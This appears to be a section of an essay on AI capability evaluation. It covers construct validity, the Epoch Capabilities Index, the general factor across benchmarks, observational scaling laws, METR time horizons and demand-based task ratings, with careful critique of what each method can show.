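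Propensities have the same form as capabilities, but they vary with a different part of π, the incentives in the situation rather than the demands of the task. For a cyberattack, the complexity of the chain of exploits is a demand, while a prompt that presents the attack as justified changes the incentives. Some features probably affect both. A long task may be harder and also less attractive to a system trained to be brief. Demands and incentives can be conceptually independent, as Voudouris and colleagues say, but an evaluator who varies only the length of a task won't know which of the two lowered the score.

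A measured disposition explains more than a dormitive virtue does. Suppose a glass breaks under any blow of more than 20 newtons. "It broke because it is fragile" then means that a blow of 30 newtons was enough, that a blow of 10 would not have been, and that a tougher glass would have survived. Molière's candidate couldn't say what dose of opium would be too small to cause sleep. If an evaluator knew that a model usually fails on problems that take more than about eight steps of reasoning, "it isn't capable enough" would be an informative explanation of its failure on a twelve-step problem.

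Voudouris and colleagues insist that a disposition has a causal basis and is not just a statistical regularity, but they don't think an evaluator needs to know the mechanism. For example, someone can measure the force needed to break a glass without knowing why glass breaks. They are right, but this leaves the cause unspecified. Varying the demands on one model shows that the demands affect its success, but not which properties of the model matter. Testing two models on the same tasks under the same conditions can show that a difference in performance comes from the models, but it doesn't identify what in them causes it.

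They also describe a capability in two ways that are hard to combine, sometimes as the function that links situations to behaviour and sometimes as something underlying that explains the pattern of performance. The function can explain why a model failed on one problem, but only something in the model can explain why the function has the shape it does.

The comparison with fragility is weakest where it matters most for circularity. Physicists can measure force without breaking any glasses, but Voudouris and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet know which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for language models. Inferring difficulty from failures would bring the circularity back, so Voudouris and colleagues propose a procedure that requires evaluators to measure demands before they test the system.

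### Three views of what a test measures

Psychologists have long debated similar questions under the name of construct validity. A construct is a property, such as reasoning ability, that they measure only through indicators such as test scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies three views of construct validity to language models. These views imply different answers to whether a model can succeed *because* it is capable.

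Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations, which together form a network. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben uses as an example, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and people who reason well should also tend to have good working memory. On this view, it is not circular to say that a model continued a sequence because it reasons well. The claim implies that the model probably has good working memory too, and this could turn out to be false, just as Meehl's sunflower seeds could have failed to strengthen lever-pressing. But if the network contains only correlations, the explanation is thin, since it places the success in a wider pattern but leaves out what produces that pattern.

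Freiesleben proposes computing a model's reasoning score as a weighted average of its scores on reasoning tasks. Using that average to explain success on one of those tasks would bring back the problem of statistical overlap, so the prediction about working memory is a better test.

Messick, and later Kane, asked whether the evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score. For example, someone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score needs evidence that the score predicts success with tax forms. On this view, "it succeeded because it is capable" is another inference that people may draw if they can support it. The view is little help in supporting it because, as Freiesleben complains, it leaves unclear what the construct is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network like Cronbach and Meehl's.

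Borsboom takes the simpler and more demanding view that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. If both conditions hold, "it succeeded because it reasons well" can be an ordinary causal explanation, but the explanation is false if no such property exists.

Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models. Human reasoning is plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms, but it is less clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Defenders of the causal view could identify the capability with the behaviour, but a model's behaviour on one test doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so the view would no longer be causal. Or they could conclude that nobody can measure capabilities in language models. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because talk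 of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

The best reply appeals to research on models' internal mechanisms. If researchers found a mechanism that produced success across many reasoning tasks, the word "reasoning" would have something to refer to. Freiesleben answers that researchers have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone has met Borsboom's conditions yet, but not to reject them. A causal claim can be true before anyone can prove it, and the cause need not be a single component, just as no single part of a glass makes it fragile. But defenders do need the same property to cause success across the tasks. If sequences, syllogisms and planning problems depend on unrelated mechanisms, the successes have no shared cause that "reasoning" could refer to.

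Freiesleben prefers the network view, though Borsboom objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben agrees that correlations don't establish a cause, but replies that a real cause would produce them, so a network has to fit the data to be adequate. Freiesleben also thinks a good fit partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology, even if there is no common cause. That may be right, but the vocabulary wouldn't explain why the correlations exist.

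A poor fit between scores and theory is harder to interpret. Some studies suggest that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are bad or the theory of human cognition doesn't apply to language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate their benchmarks properly. This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who always blamed the tests could keep any theory, whatever the results.

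### One set of answers, several capabilities

Evaluators rarely say what they mean by capability, and the definition they choose can change their conclusions. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, the position paper that criticized plain averages, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that every evaluation should state its theory of capability. To show why, they applied four theories to the same seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using eight tasks that included finding rhymes, recognizing sarcasm, judging causes and recommending films.

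Jo and Wilson also gave the models several wordings of each question. In the simplest theory, a model's score on a question is θ + s(x) + ε, where θ now stands for its capability on that question, s(x) is the effect of the wording x, and ε is random error. If a benchmark has only one wording per question, nobody can separate θ from s(x). Using several wordings helps if their effects average out to zero, which Jo and Wilson have to assume.

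This first theory equates capability with average accuracy. Item response theory, the latent-variable approach, also accounts for the difficulty of each question. The other two theories divide capability into skills that the researchers specify. A cognitive diagnostic model links each question to the skills it requires, such as addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. A Bayesian network skill model also allows some skills to depend on others.

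Average accuracy and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory separated some models that accuracy could not, and it needed fewer questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate on sarcasm and on a word-category task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score on sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

Applied to the same tasks and models, the two skill-based theories gave mostly similar results but disagreed about social reasoning. The models did badly at recommending films and judging causes, while the sarcasm task gave better evidence of social reasoning. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could account for the bad film recommendations. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, and weak world knowledge could explain much of this failure, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly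 higher.

One researcher could therefore say that a model recommends films badly because it is poor at social reasoning, while another could blame its limited knowledge of the world. The answers alone don't show which is right, but a separate test of the model's knowledge of films might. Jo and Wilson were not trying to find the correct theory. Most of the estimates agreed, so their demonstration shows only that the choice of theory can matter.

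Jo and Wilson add that all these theories come from tests of people and treat mistakes as random. Language models make systematic mistakes that depend on wording, context and settings. Some human tests also use response time as a sign of effort or fluency, but a model's response time may mostly reflect its hardware or network delays.

Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to complete an "Evaluation Card". It records what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. Some developers would reply that benchmarks are only rough tools for improving systems quickly, or that a benchmark only needs to predict how a system will perform in use. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but they object when people reuse the scores as evidence of general progress or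 safety without revisiting the assumptions behind them.

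## What statistical analysis of benchmark scores can show

Evaluators usually start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Many then reduce the table to a capability index, which gives each model one number for its overall capability. Because the index is calculated from the scores, it may only restate them. But it can also be used to predict scores that aren't in the table yet, and new results can show those predictions to be wrong.

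### From a table to one number

The simplest method is the Rasch model, a form of item response theory that gives each system a single ability score and each question a single difficulty score. The system's ability minus the question's difficulty equals the logarithm of the odds that the system answers correctly. If one system's ability is one unit higher than another's, its odds of success are about 2.7 times as high on every question. This is a strong assumption, and real data may not fit it.

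Researchers often know only a model's overall score on a benchmark, not its answers to individual questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to whole benchmarks. For model m and benchmark b, their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and is low when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

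On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) = 0.88. A model that scores 27% has a capability 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) = 0.27. The first model is therefore 3 units more capable than the second.

The formula can also connect tests that few models have in common. Suppose the weaker model, A, also scores 73% on an easier benchmark and the stronger model, B, scores 27% on a harder one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, then A has capability 1, the middle benchmark has difficulty 2, B has capability 4, and the hard benchmark has difficulty 5. B should therefore score 98% on the easy benchmark and A should score 2% on the hard one, although neither model has taken the test in question.

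Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their program started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

### What the scores leave open

Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty in the example would not change any predicted score, because only the gaps matter. Neither would halving them all and doubling every slope. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher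 score doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that these two models have no uncertainty on the scale, and that every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them.

Temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero and unit, but people can still use them to compare differences. Epoch AI's *FAQ* similarly says that the absolute slope of the index's trend is meaningless, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Changing the zero or unit doesn't affect this comparison, but using a different curve may change the result.

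Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the same benchmark. The table shows how much capability each new model adds if scores follow the S-shaped curve and if they rise in a straight line, counting the first year's gain as 1:

| Change in score | Gain on the S-shaped curve | Gain on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
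| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Progress is steady on the first reading and slows by more than two thirds on the second. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes on their data, cutting the straight line off at 0% and 100%, and compared them using ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth. The two shapes did about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.864 and 0.868, so the scores gave little reason to prefer one set of intervals to the other. The shapes differ most near the top and bottom of a benchmark, so the choice probably matters less with many benchmarks of staggered difficulty than it does in this example.

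If each benchmark can have its own rising curve relating capability to score, analysts can rescale capability in any way that keeps the models in order, redraw the curves to match, and fit the scores equally well. The scores would then support a ranking but would not show whether one gap was bigger than another. Anyone who uses an index to say that the pace of AI progress has doubled is assuming that all the benchmarks share one curve, apart from shifts and stretches.

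### Whether ability and difficulty only define each other

Voudouris and colleagues call fitted ability and difficulty circular, and give several reasons not to read them as measurements. A fitted difficulty doesn't show what makes a question hard, so researchers can't use it to write a new question of a chosen difficulty. Two questions with the same difficulty may need entirely different skills. The estimates also shift when researchers add stronger systems or remove weaker ones, although a system's capability doesn't depend on which other systems took the test.

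The charge of circularity is fair for models A and B as described so far. The example has four scores and four numbers to estimate, once the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0. Whatever the four scores were, some choice of those numbers would fit them, so the results could not have been evidence against the scale.

Suppose A then takes the hard benchmark, adding a fifth score. The scale predicts 2%, but A scores 60%. A now beats B on the hard benchmark and loses to B on the middle one. No single ranking of the two fits both results, whatever the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks, so A and B must differ in more than how much they have of one capability.

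The index is open to this kind of failure because Ho and colleagues estimated 253 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less the two that fix the scale) from more than five times as many scores. The fit did fail in places. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models beat their predicted scores on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left of the scores after removing the main dimension. Ho and colleagues describe the "Claudiness" of the title as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

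The fitted capabilities also predicted time horizons, a separate measure of how long a task models can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is good evidence that the index reflects more than performance on the benchmarks used to build it, although the index and time horizons both rise over time, which makes a close match easier to get.

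The complaint about other test-takers is partly a complaint about the arbitrary zero. If the Rasch model were exactly right, adding stronger systems could move the zero but, apart from sampling error, would not change the gap between any two systems. With real data, the gaps may change too. Ho and colleagues checked a related problem, whether the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, by estimating the rate of progress 100 times with some benchmarks randomly dropped. With all the benchmarks, the best systems improved by 0.55 units a year. The median across the 100 trials was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimated rate therefore didn't depend much on any particular few benchmarks. This only partly answers the complaint, because they dropped benchmarks, not systems.

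Voudouris and colleagues accept that item response theory need not be circular. Their example is a memory test in which people try to remember a series of items while distractors interrupt them. A psychological theory predicts more errors when the distractors are the same items in a different order than when the order matches. Psychologists therefore know which version should be harder before anyone takes the test, and they use the statistical model to refine the measurement.

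Without such a theory, successful predictions show that the index is more than a definition, but not what it measures. Even if an analyst removes the benchmark being explained and any close copies of it before refitting the index, saying that a model did well on that benchmark because it has a high index only means that models which do well on the other tests tend to do well on this one, which could have been false but explains little.

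### The general factor

A single number can summarize a model's benchmark scores reasonably well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It is harder to justify crediting a model with a specifically mathematical ability when mathematics scores correlate only slightly more with each other than with other scores.

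Principal component analysis measures how strongly scores vary together. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If p tests have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is (1 + (p − 1)r) / p. For four tests, the share is 25% if they are uncorrelated and 62.5% if every pair correlates at 0.5.

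Psychologists have known for over a century that people's scores on different cognitive tests are correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50. The largest factor behind such correlations is called the general factor, or g. Ilić and Gignac looked for one in 591 language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, reports that they found an average correlation between tests of 0.73, higher than in people, and a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had first tried to sort the tests into separate abilities taken from a theory of human cognition, but could not get an acceptable fit.

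Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations between scores on 14 benchmarks across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Krakauer points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. A model could therefore do many things without there being a general factor.

Comparing models from different years can produce a general factor almost by itself. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when sparse data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose scores on two tests are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. If the next year's models score 20 points higher on both tests, pooling equal numbers of models from the two years raises the correlation from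 0 to 0.8. The correlation reflects real improvement between years, but it doesn't show whether a model that beats its contemporaries on one test will beat them on the other.

Even among people of the same age, a general factor need not come from a single general ability. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed an alternative called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from reading, which may then help with reasoning. In their model, each ability has its own limit, unrelated to the limits of the others. When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus a fraction of each other ability's level.

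Suppose four abilities have limits with equal variance, and each ability gains a fifth of the level of each of the other three. The equations then give a correlation of 0.67 between every pair of abilities, and the first component accounts for 75% of the variance. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, but the model contains no general ability, only four separate limits and the links between them.

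Something similar could happen during a language model's training if practice on code improves its reasoning and better reasoning helps it with mathematics. But a shared cause, such as a larger model or more training data, could produce the same correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Predicting models that don't exist yet

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components to predict model performance in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's errors to the amount of computation used to train it. Fitting one usually requires training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive. The result applies only to that family of models, because families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into performance.

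Ruan and colleagues used 77 public models from 21 families and reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three components. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with R² above 0.9. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score on a new task from its three components.

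To test the method, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks "emergent" because performance seemed to jump from near chance once models reached a certain size. These tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit numbers. The components predicted the larger models' scores far better than training computation did, and the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves.

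Ruan and colleagues took care not to predict an ability from benchmarks that already test it. For the arithmetic tasks, they removed a benchmark of mathematical word problems from the inputs, because solving those problems may already require the same arithmetic. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from weaker models' results and ordinary benchmarks that don't involve acting as an agent. The prediction was close, and it relied heavily on programming scores.

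They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, and that September compared them with the results of 20 newer models. The predictions for the supposedly emergent tasks were accurate, including for Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models. Nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that had not yet been released. This is some of the best evidence that numbers extracted from a table of scores can predict results outside that table.

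Ruan and colleagues define their capabilities as weighted sums of benchmark scores, not as something hidden behind the scores. Saying that GPT-4 is a good agent because these sums are high therefore means that models with such scores tend to be good agents. That relationship is useful for prediction and isn't true by definition, but it doesn't identify what makes GPT-4 good at programming and at acting as an agent.

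### Whether the first component is just size

Kearns suspected that the first component was largely a stand-in for model size. In the thesis, Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The test used 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which range from counting objects to recognizing sarcasm.

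Kearns compared three ways of extracting capabilities from the scores. The first was a latent factor model of the kind psychologists use, in which a few unobserved factors produce the scores and each task also has its own random error. The second was the method of Ruan and colleagues, which does not model this error separately, so a quirk in one task's format can affect the capability estimates. The third, Kearns's own "structured capabilities model", combines the two by keeping the error terms and letting each capability depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values that an AI model learns in training.

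In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that leaderboard scores contain substantial noise of unknown size, so it is unclear when a ranking reflects a real difference in capability. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard to separate the sources of variation in scores.

In Kearns's tests of the second method, the first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variance. In a typical run, parameter count explained about 53% of the differences between models on that component. The ordinary latent factor model gave similar results. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks had in common, and parameter count could explain about 47% of that variance. Kearns concludes that the capability both methods appear to find is really model size, and calls the general factor illusory.

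The data support the weaker conclusion that parameter count explains about half of the dominant component. When Kearns removed the part of each task's scores that parameter count could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may still come from the amount of training data, which is also a form of scale, since a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less.

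In the structured model, the largest factor had only 41% of the common variance and the next had 36%. Kearns attributes the loss of a dominant factor to including parameter count. But the thesis also reports a version that leaves out parameter count and changes only the curve, from a straight line to an S shape. Its largest factors had 41% and 37%, so the change of curve was enough to break up the dominant factor. The three main factors in the structured model also still correlated with parameter count, with R² values between 0.38 and 0.55, which suggests that the model spread size across several capabilities rather than separating it from capability.

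Kearns then tested prediction. For each task in turn, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how the remaining task depended on them, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The errors below are averages of squared errors on a transformed scale, so only their relative size means anything:

| Basis for the prediction | Average error on held-out tasks |
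|---|---|
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Kearns's structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

The structured model beat the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the total gap came from one task that all three methods predicted badly, which involved working out when someone could have done something. The comparison with parameter count is more informative. If the components were only a stand-in for parameter count, the two should have predicted about equally well, but the components' average error was less than half that of parameter count.

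Anyone can count a model's parameters without testing it, so explaining a high score by the model's size can't be circular in the way that explaining it by a fitted capability can. The size explanation may still be false. Kearns's data are observational, and Kearns declines to draw causal conclusions from them.

### Benchmarks chosen to separate current models

All these methods take as given a set of benchmarks that evaluators choose with current models in mind. A test that every model passes or every model fails is useless for comparing them, so designers aim for tasks that the best models get right some of the time. Ho and colleagues say that Epoch AI's collection prioritizes benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered. An index built on such tests mostly reflects the tasks on which models currently differ, which may not be the tasks that matter most to users.

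The mix of tests in an index can distort the apparent rate of progress. Suppose models improve by 2 points a year at reasoning and not at all at vision. An index that weights the two equally rises by 1 point a year. If designers then publish many new reasoning tests, and reasoning comes to make up three quarters of the index, the index rises by 1.5 points a year, although the models are improving exactly as before.

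Ho and colleagues found that the yearly improvement of the best models roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Developers began releasing models trained to reason at length later that year, and many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding or long chains of reasoning. The speed-up could be real, an effect of the new tests, or both. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. Each simulated model had only one kind of capability, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when new tests favour the new models' strengths.

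Choosing tests this way doesn't make the index true by definition, because a designer can make a test hard enough to separate the leading models but can't easily decide in advance which of them will score highest. Selection could still exaggerate the general factor if designers tend to drop tests that rank models in an unexpected order. A good check would be to draw tasks at random from some real activity, such as requests to a company's help desk. If the index predicted performance on those tasks as well as it predicts performance on other benchmarks, the selection of benchmarks would matter much less.

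Kalaitzidis argues that evaluation helps to make a capability what it is, because the field's idea of the capability shrinks to what benchmarks detect. This is a stronger claim than saying that an unrepresentative set of tests gives a skewed picture of a capability that exists independently of them. Kalaitzidis calls this feedback loop the circularity problem and compares it to what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect, in which classifying things changes the things classified. As a result, the field can't see what it is missing, because its tests can't detect it.

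If developers were optimising for particular benchmarks, models should look more capable on those than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this with benchmarks released since 2024, counting a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one leading developer had published a result on it. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on those benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against such optimisation, but it barely weakens Kalaitzidis's claim, because the other benchmarks may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as reasoning.

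Kalaitzidis's evidence is an audit of one proposal, for systems that would keep learning from the world without human-run training. The audit argues that a system could pass the suggested tests without learning this way. That may be a good criticism of the proposal, but it can't show that a whole field has changed what it means by a capability. Showing that would require comparing how researchers defined "reasoning" or "learning" before and after the main benchmarks appeared.

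Kalaitzidis says the framework, which derives tests from an explicit theory of each capability, should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as those tests do. This is a fair criterion, provided that the people who choose the new conditions don't use the same theory to decide which behaviour is relevant. Ruan and colleagues successfully predicted agents' scores, but this is weak evidence against the framework because those scores also came from benchmarks.

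Taken literally, the strong claim also undermines itself. If a capability became nothing more than what the benchmarks detect, the benchmarks could not miss any of it. Kalaitzidis can say that they miss something only by keeping another idea of the capability, taken from older theories of learning. The claim is more plausible when applied to researchers' definitions than to the systems, since a deployed model's ability to learn from its mistakes doesn't depend on whether anyone has written a benchmark for it.

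## Tests whose difficulty is fixed in advance

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the high jump to explain what benchmark scores leave out. A coach can state a jumper's ability in metres because someone has measured the height of the bar. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can tell that a three-metre bar is out of reach, but knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts isn't enough to predict the next jump. Estimating ability and difficulty together from a table of scores is like judging the height of a bar by how many jumpers knocked it off.

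Evaluators can avoid circularity by rating a task's demands, the features that make it harder, before any AI system attempts it. They then look for the level of demand at which a system begins to fail.

### From demands to a success curve

Voudouris and colleagues set out this approach in four steps and illustrate it with arithmetic problems:

| Step | What the evaluator does | Arithmetic example |
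|---|---|---|
| Define the system | States exactly what is under test | One language model, kept the same throughout |
| Hypothesise what makes tasks hard | Names features that should affect success | Number of steps, length of the numbers, complexity of the carrying |
| Rate the tasks | Measures those features before testing the system | Count the steps and digits in each problem |
| Map demands to success | Varies the features and records how often the system succeeds | Find the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds |

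Defining the system matters because the same model can behave differently in different products. A model that can write harmful text may never do so in a product that has a filter, and an evaluator who tests that product is testing the model and the filter together.

The hypotheses about difficulty can be wrong at first. Early thermometer makers had false theories of heat, but they made progress because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. Researchers avoid circularity by rating the tasks beforehand.

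As the hypothetical arithmetic example illustrates, this kind of test gives the evaluator a curve, or a surface if there are several demands, instead of a single accuracy figure. Success might collapse after a certain number of steps, or decline gradually as the numbers get longer. Two models that both score 60% on a mixed set of problems could fail for different reasons, one on long numbers and the other on long chains of steps.

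Voudouris and colleagues also hope to estimate abilities that are unsafe to test directly, such as designing a virus. Engineers estimate how much load a material can bear without breaking every sample, and evaluators could similarly test a model on harmless tasks that make the same demands as the dangerous ones. Voudouris and colleagues admit that finding these shared demands is the main difficulty. The estimate also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range, which is hard to check when testing there is forbidden.

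### Counting the size of a problem

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, ran an experiment similar to the arithmetic example. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models to imitate its large model R1. The models had to add n whole numbers, check whether n brackets were properly nested, say whether a string of n binary digits contained an even or odd number of ones, or pick out the item at a given position in a list of n. For each task, the researchers generated 100 random problems at each of a dozen sizes, from n = 2 to n = 500.

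Success fell roughly exponentially as the problems got bigger. Their formula for the chance of solving a problem of size n is

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the chance of success on the smallest problems, p∞ is the lowest level that success falls to, and ν sets how slowly it falls. Laber and colleagues use ν to measure capability. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If success starts at 100% and falls to zero, it passes 50% when n is about 0.69ν, or sums of about 18 numbers for the smallest model and 252 for the largest.

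An exponential decline would result if a model had the same small chance of a slip at every number. If that chance is ε, the model gets through n numbers without a slip with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and ν is about 1/ε. On this reading, the smallest model slips about once every 26 numbers and the largest about once every 364. A researcher could test this by checking where each sum goes wrong.

Problem size is about as independent of model performance as a measure of difficulty can be, because the researcher chooses the size, n, before generating the problem. These models did worse on larger problems, which is a real finding because their success rate could have stayed flat as n grew.

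However, ν can only compare models on the same task. It can't put different tasks on a common scale, because adding 100 numbers and finding an item in a list of 100 are not equally hard. The measure also reflects more than the ability to calculate. Laber and colleagues stopped each answer after 75,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, and counted unfinished reasoning as a failure. On long bracket problems, the larger models levelled off near 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, while the smaller ones fell close to zero because they often gave no answer.

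### Timing people

Most useful tasks don't come with a natural size. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time that skilled people need for a task as its measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). People first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits the curve

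P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index, t is the human time, α is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, halving the length of a task doubles the odds, so a task half as long as the horizon has a 67% chance.

METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, just under five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, reached 719 minutes, about twelve hours. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

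The human times don't depend on how AI systems perform, but they do depend on which humans METR times. METR's own engineers did maintenance tasks on METR's code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to be timed. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, using their times would divide every model's horizon by ten and leave the ratios between models unchanged. If their advantage were greater on long tasks, the ratios would change too.

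Using human times also imposes a scale on the results, because the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder instead of growing by a fixed amount. Suppose each equal step in difficulty doubles the human time. A model that improves by one step a year would then double its horizon every year, and its progress would look exponential only because of how human times grow. The newer of the two Claude models has a horizon 426 minutes longer than the older one's, a gain larger than the older one's entire horizon. Measured in minutes, this single version upgrade would, strangely, count as more progress than everything in AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings.

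There is a reasonable economic argument for the minutes scale. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can take on tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them. But this doesn't show that the system has become twice as capable, and METR itself warns against reading the horizon as a measure of general ability.

The choice of scale affects claims about the pace of progress, but it matters much less for explaining a failure. If a model with a horizon of a few hours fails a task that takes people a week, the task's length is a good explanation whether the evaluator counts in minutes or doublings, because both scales put the tasks in the same order.

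Even when difficulty is fixed in advance, a fitted curve with the wrong shape can also distort the estimate. METR's collection combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and success may fall more sharply with length among the longer ones. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks to successes and refitting the curve lowers the model's horizon by about a quarter. The single curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, so better results produce a lower estimate of capability.

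### Rating any written task

A task can take a long time without being hard. Ten easy additions take longer than one and leave more room for mistakes, but they don't require better arithmetic. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore rate length separately from other demands. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales: 11 for cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five for areas of knowledge, one for length, and one for how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorized a common one. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

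Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above, with a written description and three example questions for every level. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. Zhou and colleagues wanted about a tenth as many people to succeed at each level as at the one below, so that roughly one person in ten could answer a level-2 question and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. They drew on education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended the pattern to the others as a rule of thumb.

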